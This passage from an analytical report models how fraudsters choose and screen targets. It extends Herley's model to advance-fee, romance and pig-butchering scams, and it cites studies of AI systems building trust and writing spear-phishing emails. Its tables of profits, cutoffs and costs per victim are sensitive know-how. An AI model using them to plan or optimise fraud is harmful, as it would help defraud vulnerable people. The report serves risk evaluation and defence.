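| Non-viable people pursued | 16,380 | 1,290 |
| Return from pursuing everyone | $0 | −$900,000 |
| Return with the best cutoff | $572,000 | $18,000 |

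When the density of viable targets falls tenfold, the number of victims falls about 24-fold, because the fraudster also pursues a smaller share of those targets. The score is as accurate as before, but when viable targets are rare, a person needs a much higher score to have a 10% chance of being one.

At a density of 1 in 100, a persuasion evaluation on a random sample would measure a success rate of about 1%. Anyone who compared that rate with the costs would conclude that the fraud loses money, because pursuing everyone would lose $900,000. But a fraudster who screens makes $18,000 from the same population.

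The average also understates the fraudster's success rate by more when viable targets are rarer, which is when there are fewest victims in total. At a density of 1 in 10, a third of the people the fraudster pursues are viable, a lift of 3.3. At 1 in 100, 21% are, a lift of 21.

How well the fraudster copes when viable targets are rare depends on the score. The next table gives the best share of viable targets to pursue when a success is worth 20 times the cost of a failure. As before, the scores follow bell curves.

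| Density | AUC 0.9 | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 30% | 68% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 40% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.6% | 17% |

Even the weakest of these scores is far better than the scores researchers have built from people's traits. The Chicago experiment's scam-awareness questionnaire had an AUC of about 0.63. With a score that weak, and a gain from each success nine times the loss from each failure, the fraudster would pursue 59% of viable targets at a density of 1 in 10. At 1 in 100, they would pursue fewer than one viable target in a million, because almost nobody's score would be high enough to suggest a 10% chance of paying.

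Differences in which schemes people fall for also protect them, since someone who would pay a fake psychic may ignore a fake lottery. Herley takes a case where a fraudster pursues 34% of viable targets and supposes that the viable targets divide equally among 20 schemes. The density of viable targets for each scheme is then a twentieth of what it was, and the best strategy reaches only 2% of the viable targets, 17 times fewer. As many people as before would fall for some scheme, but they are harder to find because each scheme works on only a twentieth of them.

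### Why a real fraudster might pursue even fewer people

The best cutoff maximises average profit, but a fraudster may run out of money before making enough attempts to earn that average. Herley gives an example in which a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of a failure and the density is 1 in 10,000. The fraudster should pursue anyone with at least a one-in-1,000 chance of paying. At $20 an attempt, $10,000 covers 500 attempts, and at those odds the chance that all 500 fail is about 61%.

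That figure is too pessimistic, because it treats everyone as only as likely to pay as the least promising person worth pursuing. With an AUC of 0.9, about one in 410 of the people above the cutoff would pay, so the chance of 500 straight failures is about 30%. Even so, a fraudster who has just failed 500 times cannot tell whether this was bad luck or the scheme will never work.

A fraudster with little money therefore has reason to be more selective than the formula suggests. If they pursue only people with at least about a one-in-20 chance of paying, they pursue 0.6% of the viable targets in this example, down from 36%.

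A fraudster can also lose money by being overconfident. Suppose he believes that one person in 1,000 is viable, that a success earns 100 times what a failure costs, and that the score has an AUC of 0.99. If in fact one person in 10,000 is viable, a success earns only 20 times what a failure costs, and the AUC is 0.9, Herley calculates that his gains from viable targets will be almost 7,000 times smaller than he expected.

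The last limit Herley describes is the difficulty of developing a good score. An AUC of 0.99 might require data on hundreds of past victims. When viable targets are rare, the fraudster needs a very accurate score to find them, but has to find many of them to develop the score. Fraudsters also compete, so he expects them to keep their results to themselves.

Established mail-fraud operations can probably get around the shortage of data, since they keep records of who paid and sell each other lists. The shortage is a more serious obstacle for newcomers and for anyone trying a new kind of fraud.

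### Why do the emails say they are from Nigeria?

A fraudster who can't build a good score can instead write a message that only promising targets will answer. Herley uses this idea to explain why so many advance-fee emails mention Nigeria, despite the suspicion it raises. In an online catalogue of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. By 2011 the scam was so well known that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" when someone typed "Nigeria". The senders already invent corrupt officials, secret deposits and narrow escapes from death, so they could easily invent a less suspicious location.

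The fraudster's expense begins only when someone replies, so the model treats those who reply as the people the fraudster pursues. Among them, those who eventually send money are true positives, and those who correspond for a while and then back out are false positives. The email functions as a screening score because its wording determines who replies.

An example with invented numbers shows how a worse email can make more money. Each person who replies and then backs out costs $50 of the fraudster's time, and each person who pays brings a net profit of $2,000. A fraudster sends one of two emails to a million people:

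| | Plausible email | Outlandish email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5,000 | 300 |
| Repliers who eventually pay | 80 | 40 |
| Repliers who back out | 4,920 | 260 |
| Return | −$86,000 | $67,000 |

The outlandish email loses half the payers but avoids nearly all the wasted correspondence. An off-putting detail is worth adding if it drives away more than *G*/*C* doubters for each payer it loses. Here *G*/*C* is 40, and the outlandish email drives away about 117 doubters for each payer lost. The explanation therefore depends on implausibility putting off a much larger share of doubters than of payers. If it put off the same share of both, the fraud would still lose money, though less of it.

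### Self-selection in economics

Economists have long studied ways to make people reveal what they know about themselves. A car insurer can't see who drives carefully, but it can offer a cheaper policy that makes customers pay the first part of any claim. Careful drivers are more likely to choose it because they expect few accidents. *Spam and the separating equilibrium* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, places Herley's argument in this tradition. A separating equilibrium is an outcome in which different types of people make different choices and so reveal their types.

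The fraudster and the insurer face the same problem, and both solve it by designing an offer that appeals mainly to the people they want. The comparison is inexact because a careful driver chooses the policy that suits them, while someone who answers the email makes a mistake. Herley's model also doesn't include recipients who weigh up what to do, so it doesn't describe an equilibrium in the formal sense.

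The victim also lacks information, because they can't see that the fraudster is lying. *The Consumer Scam* (Pouryousefi and Frooman, 2017) analyses this side of the encounter. In the standard theory of contracts between an informed and an uninformed party, the uninformed one sets the terms and can use them to protect itself, but in a scam the fraudster sets the terms and the victim can only accept or refuse.

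Pouryousefi and Frooman conclude that a well-designed scam can catch even perfectly rational people. In one of their examples, a fake landlord rents an apartment for a night and then shows it to people looking for a home. An experienced renter can judge whether the apartment is worth the money, but can't tell who owns it. An implausible opening would hurt this scam by putting off people who would otherwise have paid a deposit. Herley's explanation applies instead to frauds in which people who think carefully are likely to back out.

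### Is the explanation true?

Herley has data on what the emails mention but not on how much money they make. In Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, Radu Umbres calls this missing data perhaps the weakest point of the argument. Beginners might send most of the Nigerian emails and rarely succeed, while a few better-written emails bring in most of the money. Using the Nigerian story would then be a sign of an unskilled fraudster rather than a clever one.

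Umbres also offers several reasons why a fraudster in Nigeria might tell the truth about where they are. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and it is easier to stage a meeting in a government office at home than abroad. Documents and bank accounts are easier to get locally, and Nigerians living in countries such as Britain can act as trusted accomplices. Nigeria is known for oil wealth and corruption, which suits a story about hidden millions.

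Imitation could explain why the story persists. If Nigerians ran the first successful scams, their friends and relatives may have copied a method that worked. Family and ethnic ties cross West African borders, so copying would also explain why so many of the other emails mention neighbouring countries. Umbres suggests checking where the senders really are. If many people outside Nigeria pretend to be there despite the inconvenience, that would support Herley's explanation, though the country's reputation might attract them for other reasons.

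These alternatives explain why fraudsters write the emails as they do, but they don't rule out the effect Herley describes. A fraudster who copies a relative's email without thinking still gets replies from an unusual group of people, and saves time if doubters don't write back. For measuring risk, it matters more whether the email selects profitable targets than whether its author intended it to.

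No published study seems to have compared how much money plausible and implausible opening emails bring in. That would require the number of replies and payments for each kind, and usually only fraudsters have both. However, several studies test parts of the argument.

One factor is that most people recognise the traditional Nigerian scam. Jakobsson and Yen, in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, asked 107 people to identify the main risk in each of eight emails. People did best on the two traditional Nigerian scam emails. On the four emails aimed at specific targets, such as people who had posted an advertisement or were looking for work, between 42% and 63% gave naive answers, such as that there was no risk. The participants knew they were assessing risks, so they were probably more alert than usual.

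A fraudster who mentions a fee at the start loses some replies. The University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams* describes two experiments with more than 500 adults, using material based on real prize letters. People were less inclined to respond when they had to pay a fee to claim the prize. The experiments don't show whether the people who still reply would be more likely to pay.

People who believe implausible offers differ from those who don't. In *Fraudulent Advertising Susceptibility*, an American government study, McAlvanah, Anderson and colleagues (2015) asked 254 people, mostly students, to rate advertisements, some of which made claims that were too good to be true, such as a pill that guaranteed permanent weight loss. How credible people found these claims was related to their consumer knowledge, skill with numbers, impulsivity, overconfidence and scepticism. This supports the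 idea that an implausible message sorts people by their traits, although the study measured belief rather than payment.

Whether a fraudster wants those traits depends on the type of fraud. McAlvanah and colleagues cite earlier research in which victims of lottery fraud knew less about finance than the general population, while victims of investment fraud knew more. An opening that drives away people who know about finance might therefore help a lottery fraudster but hurt an investment fraudster.

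The closest thing to a field test comes from initial coin offerings, in which a cryptocurrency project raises money by selling new digital tokens. *The economics of financial scams* (Phua, Sang and colleagues, 2023) found irregularities that fit a model in which dishonest issuers screen for naive investors, and estimated that almost half of the offerings may have been scams. An earlier version, *Trust, but verify* (2022), covered 5,935 offerings and found that issuers misrepresented the offerings' details across the websites that list them. Transaction records showed that less sophisticated investors were more likely to buy into the misrepresented offerings.

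This evidence involves real money and real self-selection, which the laboratory studies lack. But false details might make an offering look better, and less sophisticated investors might be less likely to check them. Those investors would then buy even if the issuer did not want to deter anyone. To support Herley's explanation specifically, the evidence would have to show that careful investors cause problems for a dishonest issuer, for instance by asking questions or warning others.

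Even if Herley was right about the old emails, his explanation may cover a shrinking share of fraud. Park, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Scambaiter*, report that advance-fee fraud has moved from untargeted emails to scams aimed at users of classified advertising and dating sites. Jakobsson and Yen believe that realistic openings are replacing those designed to put people off. They also point out that Park and colleagues used self-selection against the fraudsters by posting advertisements that repelled genuine buyers but attracted scammers.

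### Screening during the conversation

In Herley's model, a fraudster decides only once whether to pursue someone, before investing any time or money, and each wrong choice wastes the full investment. A real fraudster can keep judging the other person throughout the conversation and leave when the signs are bad. Leaving early wastes less on each mistake, so it becomes worthwhile to start conversations with less promising people.

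*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models how a fraudster decides whether to keep pursuing someone. The fraudster talks to either a genuine victim or a decoy, without knowing which. The decoy is an AI agent that pretends to be a victim to learn which bank accounts the fraudster uses. After each turn of the conversation, the fraudster updates the estimated probability that the victim is genuine, then decides whether to continue. The fraudster loses 5 units for each turn with a decoy and gains 100 if a victim pays.

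The simulated fraudster abandoned fewer than 1% of conversations when decoys made up 5% of contacts, and 77.6% when they made up 80%. It began losing money when decoys reached between 55% and 60% of contacts. But until decoys were very common, it still got money from about half of the genuine victims it talked to, so the decoys reduced its profits without protecting the people already in conversation with it.

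Satyam and colleagues describe these thresholds as properties of their model, not forecasts. The model leaves out real people who reply and then back out, and it counts no expense for time spent with real victims. If people who back out also took up a fraudster's time, fewer decoys might be enough to make the fraud unprofitable.

Herley had already suggested adding decoys to lower the density of viable targets. He calculates that, with an AUC of 0.9 and a success that gains 20 times what a failure loses, lowering the density from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the share of the population victimised about 45-fold. If decoys lower the density, though, most of that reduction comes from counting them in the population, since the number of real targets stays the same. The share of viable targets pursued falls from 51% to 11%, so the number of real victims falls about fivefold. Even that would take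 about nine decoys for every real person.

### What if viability is not fixed?

In the model, people either always pay or never pay, and every payer is worth the same amount to the fraudster. Real victims vary much more; for example, one-time and chronic victims of mail fraud lose different amounts.

The decision rule can account for such differences if the fraudster multiplies each person's chance of paying by the amount they would pay. A person with a 5% chance of paying $4,000 is then worth twice as much as a person with a 50% chance of paying $200. Ranking people only by their chance of paying would put these two in the wrong order.

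Density is also fixed in the model, although other fraudsters can change it. In *The Economics of Scams* (Miles and Pyne, 2017), fraudsters differ in ability, and a clumsy attempt can put a potential victim on guard before a skilled fraudster arrives. Whether a person is viable can therefore depend on who approached them earlier. Police who catch only clumsy fraudsters may increase the number of victims, because fewer people will have been put on guard.

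The model's most important omission for AI persuasion is that it holds the fraudster's persuasive skill constant. A more persuasive fraudster, or one using a more persuasive AI system, turns some non-viable people into viable targets, which raises the density of viable targets. In the example with an AUC of 0.9, where the fraudster gains nine times as much from a success as he loses from a failure, doubling the density from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 nearly triples the number of victims. There are twice as many viable targets, and it becomes worthwhile to pursue 49% of them instead of 34%.

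An evaluation could therefore understate the increase in victims even if it correctly found that a new model doubled the share of people who would pay. The calculation assumes that the score identifies the additional people who would pay as well as it did the others. They may be harder to identify, since they resisted a weaker persuader and may look more like the people who never pay. If so, the number of victims would rise by less than calculated.

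## What does it cost to find and keep a victim in advance-fee and romance fraud?

Fraudsters spend much more on targets who get further into the scam, whereas Herley's model gives every failed attempt the same cost. Advance-fee and romance fraud both start with a contact that costs little. The fraudster then holds a conversation, which takes labour, before asking for money and continuing to ask for as long as the victim pays. Most people drop out before paying, so the cost of finding one victim includes the time spent on the people who never pay.

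### How much is a good list worth?

Fraudsters who send letters pay for printing and postage. Suppose each letter costs 50 cents and one recipient in 100 pays. Finding a victim then costs $50. In the seized mail-fraud databases, first payments averaged $20 to $24, which would not cover that cost. But the average victim eventually paid $251, so the fraud could still make money if the later letters didn't cost too much.

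If one in 20 people on a better list would send money, finding a victim would cost $10. The fraudster could then pay up to $2 a name for the better list before the ordinary one became cheaper per victim. With email, a better list saves almost no money on first contact, but it can still save time on conversations that lead nowhere.

Marketing companies have sold such lists to fraudsters. Epsilon Data Management, one of the largest, agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, to resolve a criminal charge. It was charged with selling millions of Americans' data to people defrauding the elderly, according to the US Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. Epsilon admitted selling data on more than 30 million consumers between 2008 and 2017, according to AARP's *Big Data Firm Helped Fraudsters Pull Off Sweepstakes,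 Astrology Scams*. The Department of Justice announced that a second company, KBM Group, agreed to pay $42 million to settle similar charges.

Epsilon used data modelling to identify the consumers most likely to respond to marketing, according to Investment Executive's *Marketing company spun data into elder fraud, DoJ says*, so its clients were buying the results of a screening score. Some of the data came from the fraudulent clients. A company that pools data from many clients can get around the secrecy that Herley expected among fraudsters.

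After a court convicted two former Epsilon managers, the US Department of Justice reported that the company's compensation scheme had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 victims. That is about one compensated victim for every 150 people whose data Epsilon sold. This ratio doesn't measure how often the lists led to successful fraud, because some victims may never have received compensation and the fraudsters may have found others without Epsilon's help.

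### How much does each victim lose?

The table gives 2025 figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which counts cases confirmed by banks and other payment firms. The averages are total losses divided by the number of complaints or cases.

| Source and type of fraud | Complaints or cases | Total loss | Average loss | Payments per case |
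|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, romance | 23,159 | $929.3 million | $40,100 | not given |
| FBI, advance-fee | 7,762 | $155.9 million | $20,100 | not given |
| UK Finance, romance | 6,335 | £39.2 million | £6,190 | 9.7 |
| UK Finance, advance-fee | 24,080 | £58.4 million | £2,430 | 3.5 |

The American averages are much higher, possibly because people who lose a lot are more likely to complain to the FBI. UK Finance covers only payments from bank and similar accounts, and it counts each account as a separate case even if one person owns several. Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* gives a police total more than twice the banks' figure for romance fraud.

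UK Finance believes that fraudulent requests for deposits on cars and holiday rentals are driving the recent growth in advance-fee fraud. These scams have little in common with the older one about a fortune held up in Nigeria. The FBI counts fake lotteries and inheritances separately from advance-fee fraud, and reports 5,623 complaints about them, with an average loss of about $34,500.

Romance fraud involves more payments per case than any of the other seven types of fraud UK Finance tracks. Victims made 5.7 payments per case in 2020 and 9.7 in 2025, while the average payment fell from about £1,350 to £640. Fake online sales average 1.5 payments per case. FF News reports that romance fraud victims at the British bank TSB made 11 payments and lost £7,500 on average, and that the bank warned that fraudsters often spend months building trust before they ask for anything.

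A romance fraudster does much of the work before receiving any money. Once a victim has paid, the fraudster can ask again without building a new relationship. Repeat payments also matter in mail fraud, where chronic victims provided most of the money.

Losses also vary widely between victims. The FTC (2026), America's consumer protection agency, says that reported losses to romance scams rose by 22% in 2025 and came to $2,020 per person. That figure must be a median, because the average is far higher. According to NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026), which uses FTC data for the first nine months of 2025, 33,914 people reported losing a total of $1.162 billion. That is an average of about $34,300 each, compared with a median of around $2,050.

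If half of these people lost no more than $2,050, the other half accounts for at least 97% of the money lost. An evaluation that counted only how many people paid would miss most of what determines a romance fraudster's income.

### Relationships that lead to fake investments

Some of the largest losses in romance fraud appear in official statistics as investment fraud. In a "pig-butchering" scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone over a long period and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) describes how the platform or the fraudster's profile disappears once the victim has transferred large sums. The FBI reports $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, almost eight times its total for romance fraud, though not all of the cryptocurrency cases began with a relationship.

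Griffin and Mei, in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, estimated the revenue by tracing cryptocurrency from addresses that victims had reported. They found that between 2021 and 2023, $27.8 billion a year flowed into accounts probably controlled by the criminals. Changing the tracing rules gave totals between $16.9 billion and $33.8 billion.

These totals may include money from other crimes. A blockchain investigator questioned Griffin and Mei's earlier estimate of $75 billion, according to Protos' *Blockchain forensics expert has doubts over $75B 'pig butchering' report*. The researchers themselves cite a much lower figure of $4.6 billion for all crypto scams in 2023, from the analytics company Chainalysis. They note that this figure is probably too low because Chainalysis mostly counts money sent to addresses already linked to crime.

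The fraudsters spend some money to win trust by sending victims small sums that look like investment returns. Griffin and Mei found about 98,700 payments a year that fit this pattern, all below $10,000 and most often for round amounts such as $100 or $500. Even at $10,000 each, these payments would total less than $1 billion a year, or under 4% of the estimated flow.

Moving the money is cheap too. Transaction fees came to about 0.33% of the amount moved, not counting the cost of converting ordinary money into cryptocurrency and back. An earlier study put the cost of smuggling euro notes from Europe to Colombia at 7% to 16%.

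Labour is a much larger commitment. Griffin and Mei cite an estimate that criminal gangs hold 220,000 people in Southeast Asian compounds and force them to run these scams. If each victim lost $40,000, close to the FBI's average for romance fraud, $27.8 billion a year would mean about 700,000 victims. Each victim would then take roughly four months of one worker's time, or almost two years using the smaller Chainalysis total. Both figures are very rough, because the number of workers is uncertain and the average victim may lose much less than $40,000.

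### Where the labour goes

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how these operations use their workers. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them after being trafficked, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers call the fraud "romance-baiting" because "pig butchering" dehumanises victims.

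The fraud can be divided into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers contact large numbers of people. In the Line stage, they build trust with the most promising ones over weeks or months. Senior staff then take over for the Sinker stage and persuade the victim to invest.

Workers screen people mainly during the Hook stage and early in the Line stage, judging how much money each person has and how easy they would be to manipulate. They drop poor prospects because building trust takes so much time. One trafficking survivor recalled that the team decided whether to continue with each person after the first few conversations. This supports the basic idea of Herley's model, but the fraudsters decide repeatedly as they learn more.

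In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and Line stages. The other 13% handled the Sinker stage, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues describe most of the work in the first two stages as scripted, repetitive text conversation, which AI could take over.

The 87% figure comes from one division, so other operations may divide their labour differently. It also counts staff rather than hours and combines first contact with trust-building, so it can't show how much time workers spent on people who never paid.

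The gangs already use AI to save labour. From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about this, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None described an operation that had fully automated the Line stage, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models.

Automatic filters did little to make these conversations harder to run. The researchers generated 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through three moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% and the other two flagged 2% or less, but all the flagged messages were innocent, such as a friendly joke mistaken for harassment. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of artificial tax scams, so romance baiting seems hard to detect because building trust looks like ordinary friendship.

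### A week of conversation with an AI or a person

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

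The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on real scams but kept the relationship platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the app the AI recommended and four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. They also trusted the AI partner more, on a score that combined three questionnaires (p = 0.007). Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI.

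With so few participants, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human partners. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the comparison also depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If fewer did, p is between 0.07 and 0.18, and the difference could more easily be due to chance.

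The requests also differed, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, each for a different reason. Some people may have preferred one app. The human partners were also less experienced than real scam workers, who practise for months and often face violence if they miss their quotas. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI would outperform the people who run these scams.

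Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over savings. Gressel and colleagues chose the app request because research ethics ruled out simulating a real theft, and they caution that the 46% figure does not predict how many people would lose money. The study does not show that the AI could have started these relationships or kept them going unaided, because the researchers had asked participants to talk to it every day.

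Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the study, such as lack of time. If none of them would have installed either app, the installation rates among all 32 would be 31% for the AI and 13% for the human partners. A real fraudster also loses people who run out of time or interest, so even in an experiment this small, it matters whether the rate counts everyone who enrolled or only those who stayed.

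The researchers did not screen for people who were wealthy or easy to manipulate. They argue that their participants were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, so more vulnerable people might comply more often. But the instruction to keep talking would tend to raise compliance in the study, because it kept people in the conversation who might otherwise have left. It's unclear which effect is larger.

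### Success rates at different stages

Success rates in official reports can also vary widely depending on who is counted. In FTC data analysed by NordVPN, 61% of romance-scam reports involved a financial loss. Among people who reported any type of imposter scam to the FTC in 2025, about one in five lost money, according to Quartz (2026). In Australia, 14% of people who reported a scam of any kind that year had lost money, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre.

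The 61% probably describes people who had already reached a late stage of the fraud, so it doesn't mean that romance fraudsters succeed with most of the people they approach. Someone can recognise a fake toll bill immediately and report it, but a stranger's friendly message may not look like a romance scam until a relationship has formed. Many people who ignore that first message will never report anything.

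An example with invented numbers shows how much the stage matters. A fraudster contacts a million people, of whom 10,000 start a conversation, 500 form a relationship and 100 pay:

| Stage | People who reach it | Share who eventually pay | Cost per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| Conversation | 10,000 | 1% | $10 | $100,000 |
| Established relationship | 500 | 20% | $400 | $200,000 |

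The same fraud has a success rate of 0.01%, 1% or 20%, depending on the stage from which success is counted. It costs $310,000 in total, or $3,100 per victim. Almost $270,000 of the total is spent on people who never pay.

A more persuasive AI system could raise the success rate at any of these stages. The next table shows the effect of doubling the rate at one stage while the other rates and the costs per person stay the same.

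| What doubles | Victims per million contacts | Cost per victim | Victims for $310,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | $3,100 | 100 |
| Share of contacts who start a conversation | 200 | $3,050 | 102 |
| Share of conversations that become relationships | 200 | $2,550 | 122 |
| Share of relationships that lead to payment | 200 | $1,550 | 200 |

Doubling the share of people who reply, or the share who are persuaded at the end, doubles the number of victims per million contacts. But a fraudster with a fixed budget gains far more from the second improvement, because it adds victims without adding work, while doubling replies also doubles the number of conversations and relationships to pay for. If an evaluation reports only that a new model is "twice as persuasive", readers can't tell whether the fraudster would find 2% more victims or 100% more.

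Evaluators therefore need to specify which stage of the fraud their participants represent. Most experiments pay people to talk to an AI, so applying their success rates to everyone a fraudster contacts would greatly overstate the number of victims.

The same experiments can understate a fraudster's success with people in established relationships. In the example, 20% of those people pay, partly because the conversation has built trust and partly because less susceptible people have already dropped out. Gressel and colleagues gave their participants a week to build trust but did not first remove the people least likely to comply. If most of the 20% is due to less susceptible people dropping out, a random sample put through the same relationship would pay much less often.

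## Does cheap AI conversation make choosing targets more or less important?

As conversation gets cheaper, choosing targets raises the success rate of each attempt by less, but the number of victims grows. A fraudster who loses little on each failed conversation can afford to talk to less promising people, so their targets come to resemble the general population. Herley's screening model can be used to calculate the size of both effects.

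### When conversation becomes 100 times cheaper

Suppose a population of one million contains 1,000 viable targets, and each one pursued brings a net profit of $1,000. The fraudster has a screening score with an AUC of 0.9 and uses the most profitable cutoff. All dollar figures are illustrative.

| Cost of each failure | People pursued | Victims | Success rate | Profit using the score | Profit from pursuing everyone |
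|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,200 | 105 | 8.8% | $51,000 | −$49 million |
| $5 | 36,900 | 507 | 1.4% | $325,000 | −$4 million |
| $1 | 183,000 | 818 | 0.45% | $635,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.50 | 301,000 | 901 | 0.30% | $751,000 | $501,000 |
| $0.05 | 773,000 | 995 | 0.13% | $956,000 | $950,000 |

If each failed attempt costs $50, only people with at least a 4.8% chance of paying are worth pursuing, but if it costs $0.50, the threshold falls to 0.05%, half the population average.

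A persuasion evaluation on a random sample would find a 0.1% success rate in every row, because the AI's skill doesn't change. The fraudster's actual success rate is 88 times that average when failures cost $50, but only three times when they cost $0.50. Cheap conversation therefore makes the average a much better guide to success per contact, but the average doesn't reflect the rise in victims from 105 to 901.

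Part of this increase comes from spending more, since the failures cost about $55,000 in total at the higher price and $150,000 at the lower one. But a fraudster who spent only $55,000 on failures at the lower price would find about 720 victims, nearly seven times as many as at the higher price.

### When is a screening score worth most?

The score's value is the profit with it minus the best possible profit without it. When each failure costs $50, the fraud would lose money without the score, so the score is worth the full $51,000 profit. Its value rises to about $634,000 when failures cost $1, then falls to $250,000 at $0.50 and $6,000 at $0.05.

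The score is worth the most to the fraudster when pursuing everyone just breaks even. Above that cost, cheaper conversation lets the fraudster use the score on more people. Below it, the score adds less income because pursuing everyone is also profitable. When the cost of conversation falls from $50 to $0.50, the score becomes about five times as valuable in dollars, even though it raises the success rate much less. Choosing targets stops mattering to the fraudster's income only when conversation is almost free.

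### Do fraudsters still need to put off doubters?

Herley explained the outlandish Nigerian email as a way to avoid wasted correspondence. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that the work of persuading people who reply limits a scam more than the number of replies does. If a language model does that work, they argued, one person with a laptop can run hundreds or thousands of scams at once. The fraudster can then use a subtler story, which would fool far more people than the Nigerian one.

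The invented figures used earlier for a plausible and an outlandish email support this argument. The outlandish email was more profitable when each person who backed out cost $50. At $0.50, the plausible email makes about $158,000 and the outlandish one $80,000. The plausible email becomes more profitable once the cost falls below about $17, so the outlandish email loses its advantage before conversation is nearly free.

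Cheap conversation can also make more people viable targets. A fraudster would lose money on a $300 conversation with someone who would pay $200, but would profit if the conversation cost $3. In McKenzie's podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar, a software engineer, describes a con against programmers using a fake company and several rounds of job interviews. Fraudsters could always have done this, but it used to cost too much to try on ordinary people. The table keeps the number of viable targets at 1,000, so it probably understates how many more victims cheap conversation would produce.

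Schneier and Raghavan also warned that fraudsters could combine language models with the personal information that data brokers sell. They had tailoring in mind, but the same information could improve a screening score.

### What has happened since 2023

Scam operations now use AI to reach far more people, but they still employ human workers and sort their targets. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a man who was trafficked to a scam compound in Myanmar. Using software built on American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. Even if he had worked 16 hours every day, he would have had only about 35 seconds for each person, so he can't have given most of them much attention.

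*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines two sets of software that workers in such compounds used. One combines automatic replies with a system for tracking targets and passing them between scammers. Its supplier also offered a tool for screening phone numbers on messaging apps. Sorting targets has therefore continued alongside AI conversation, although these features don't show that anyone is predicting who is susceptible.

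A single operation can also run many kinds of scam. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for fake romances, investments, gambling bonuses and police fines, until OpenAI disrupted it. In Herley's model, people are safer when they are vulnerable to different schemes, but this protects them less when conversation is cheap. If the 1,000 viable targets are split equally among 20 schemes, the number of victims falls from 105 to about 2 when each failed attempt costs $50, but only from 901 to about 358 when it costs $0.50.

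WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports that Gressel and colleagues expect chatbots to take over most of the scam, with a person stepping in only for the final stage. INTERPOL (2026) estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is already 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. That figure doesn't show how much of the extra profit comes from cheaper conversation and how much from better persuasion, which affect screening differently.

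### How much does automation save in phishing?

Research on phishing emails offers a more detailed estimate of the savings. For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists. Participants expected marketing emails but didn't know the researchers would send them simulated phishing. An AI tool searched the web for information about some participants and wrote each of those people a personalized email.

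The table shows how many people clicked and how much a phisher might earn per hour after subtracting the global average wage of $2.25.

| Type of email | Share who clicked | Human time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control) | 12% | 15 minutes | −$0.80 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | $1.20 |
| Written by AI | 54% | 1 minute | $98.00 |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $39.70 |

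The researchers assigned people to the four groups at random, so the experiment tested tailoring but not target selection. Each group had only about 25 people, and the true click rate for the AI emails could be from about 35% to 71%. The tie with the human experts is also hard to interpret. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, and in 11 of the 24 copies a formatting error extended the link over 25 extra words. Eight of the 11 people who received those copies clicked, compared with five of the other 13, though this difference could be due to chance.

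The profit estimates depend on what happens after the click, which the experiment didn't measure. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, a rate taken from ordinary marketing, and that each payoff is worth $136. They estimated that building the AI tool would cost about $16,000 and that a phisher would recover this after targeting 9,878 people. With other plausible rates, that number ranged from 2,832 to 45,860.

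Under Herley's condition for pursuing everyone, these savings reduce the share of people who must yield a payoff. At the global average wage, an expert's email costs about $1.14, so emailing everyone is profitable only if at least one person in 120 yields a payoff. An AI email costs about nine cents, which lowers the threshold to one person in 1,550.

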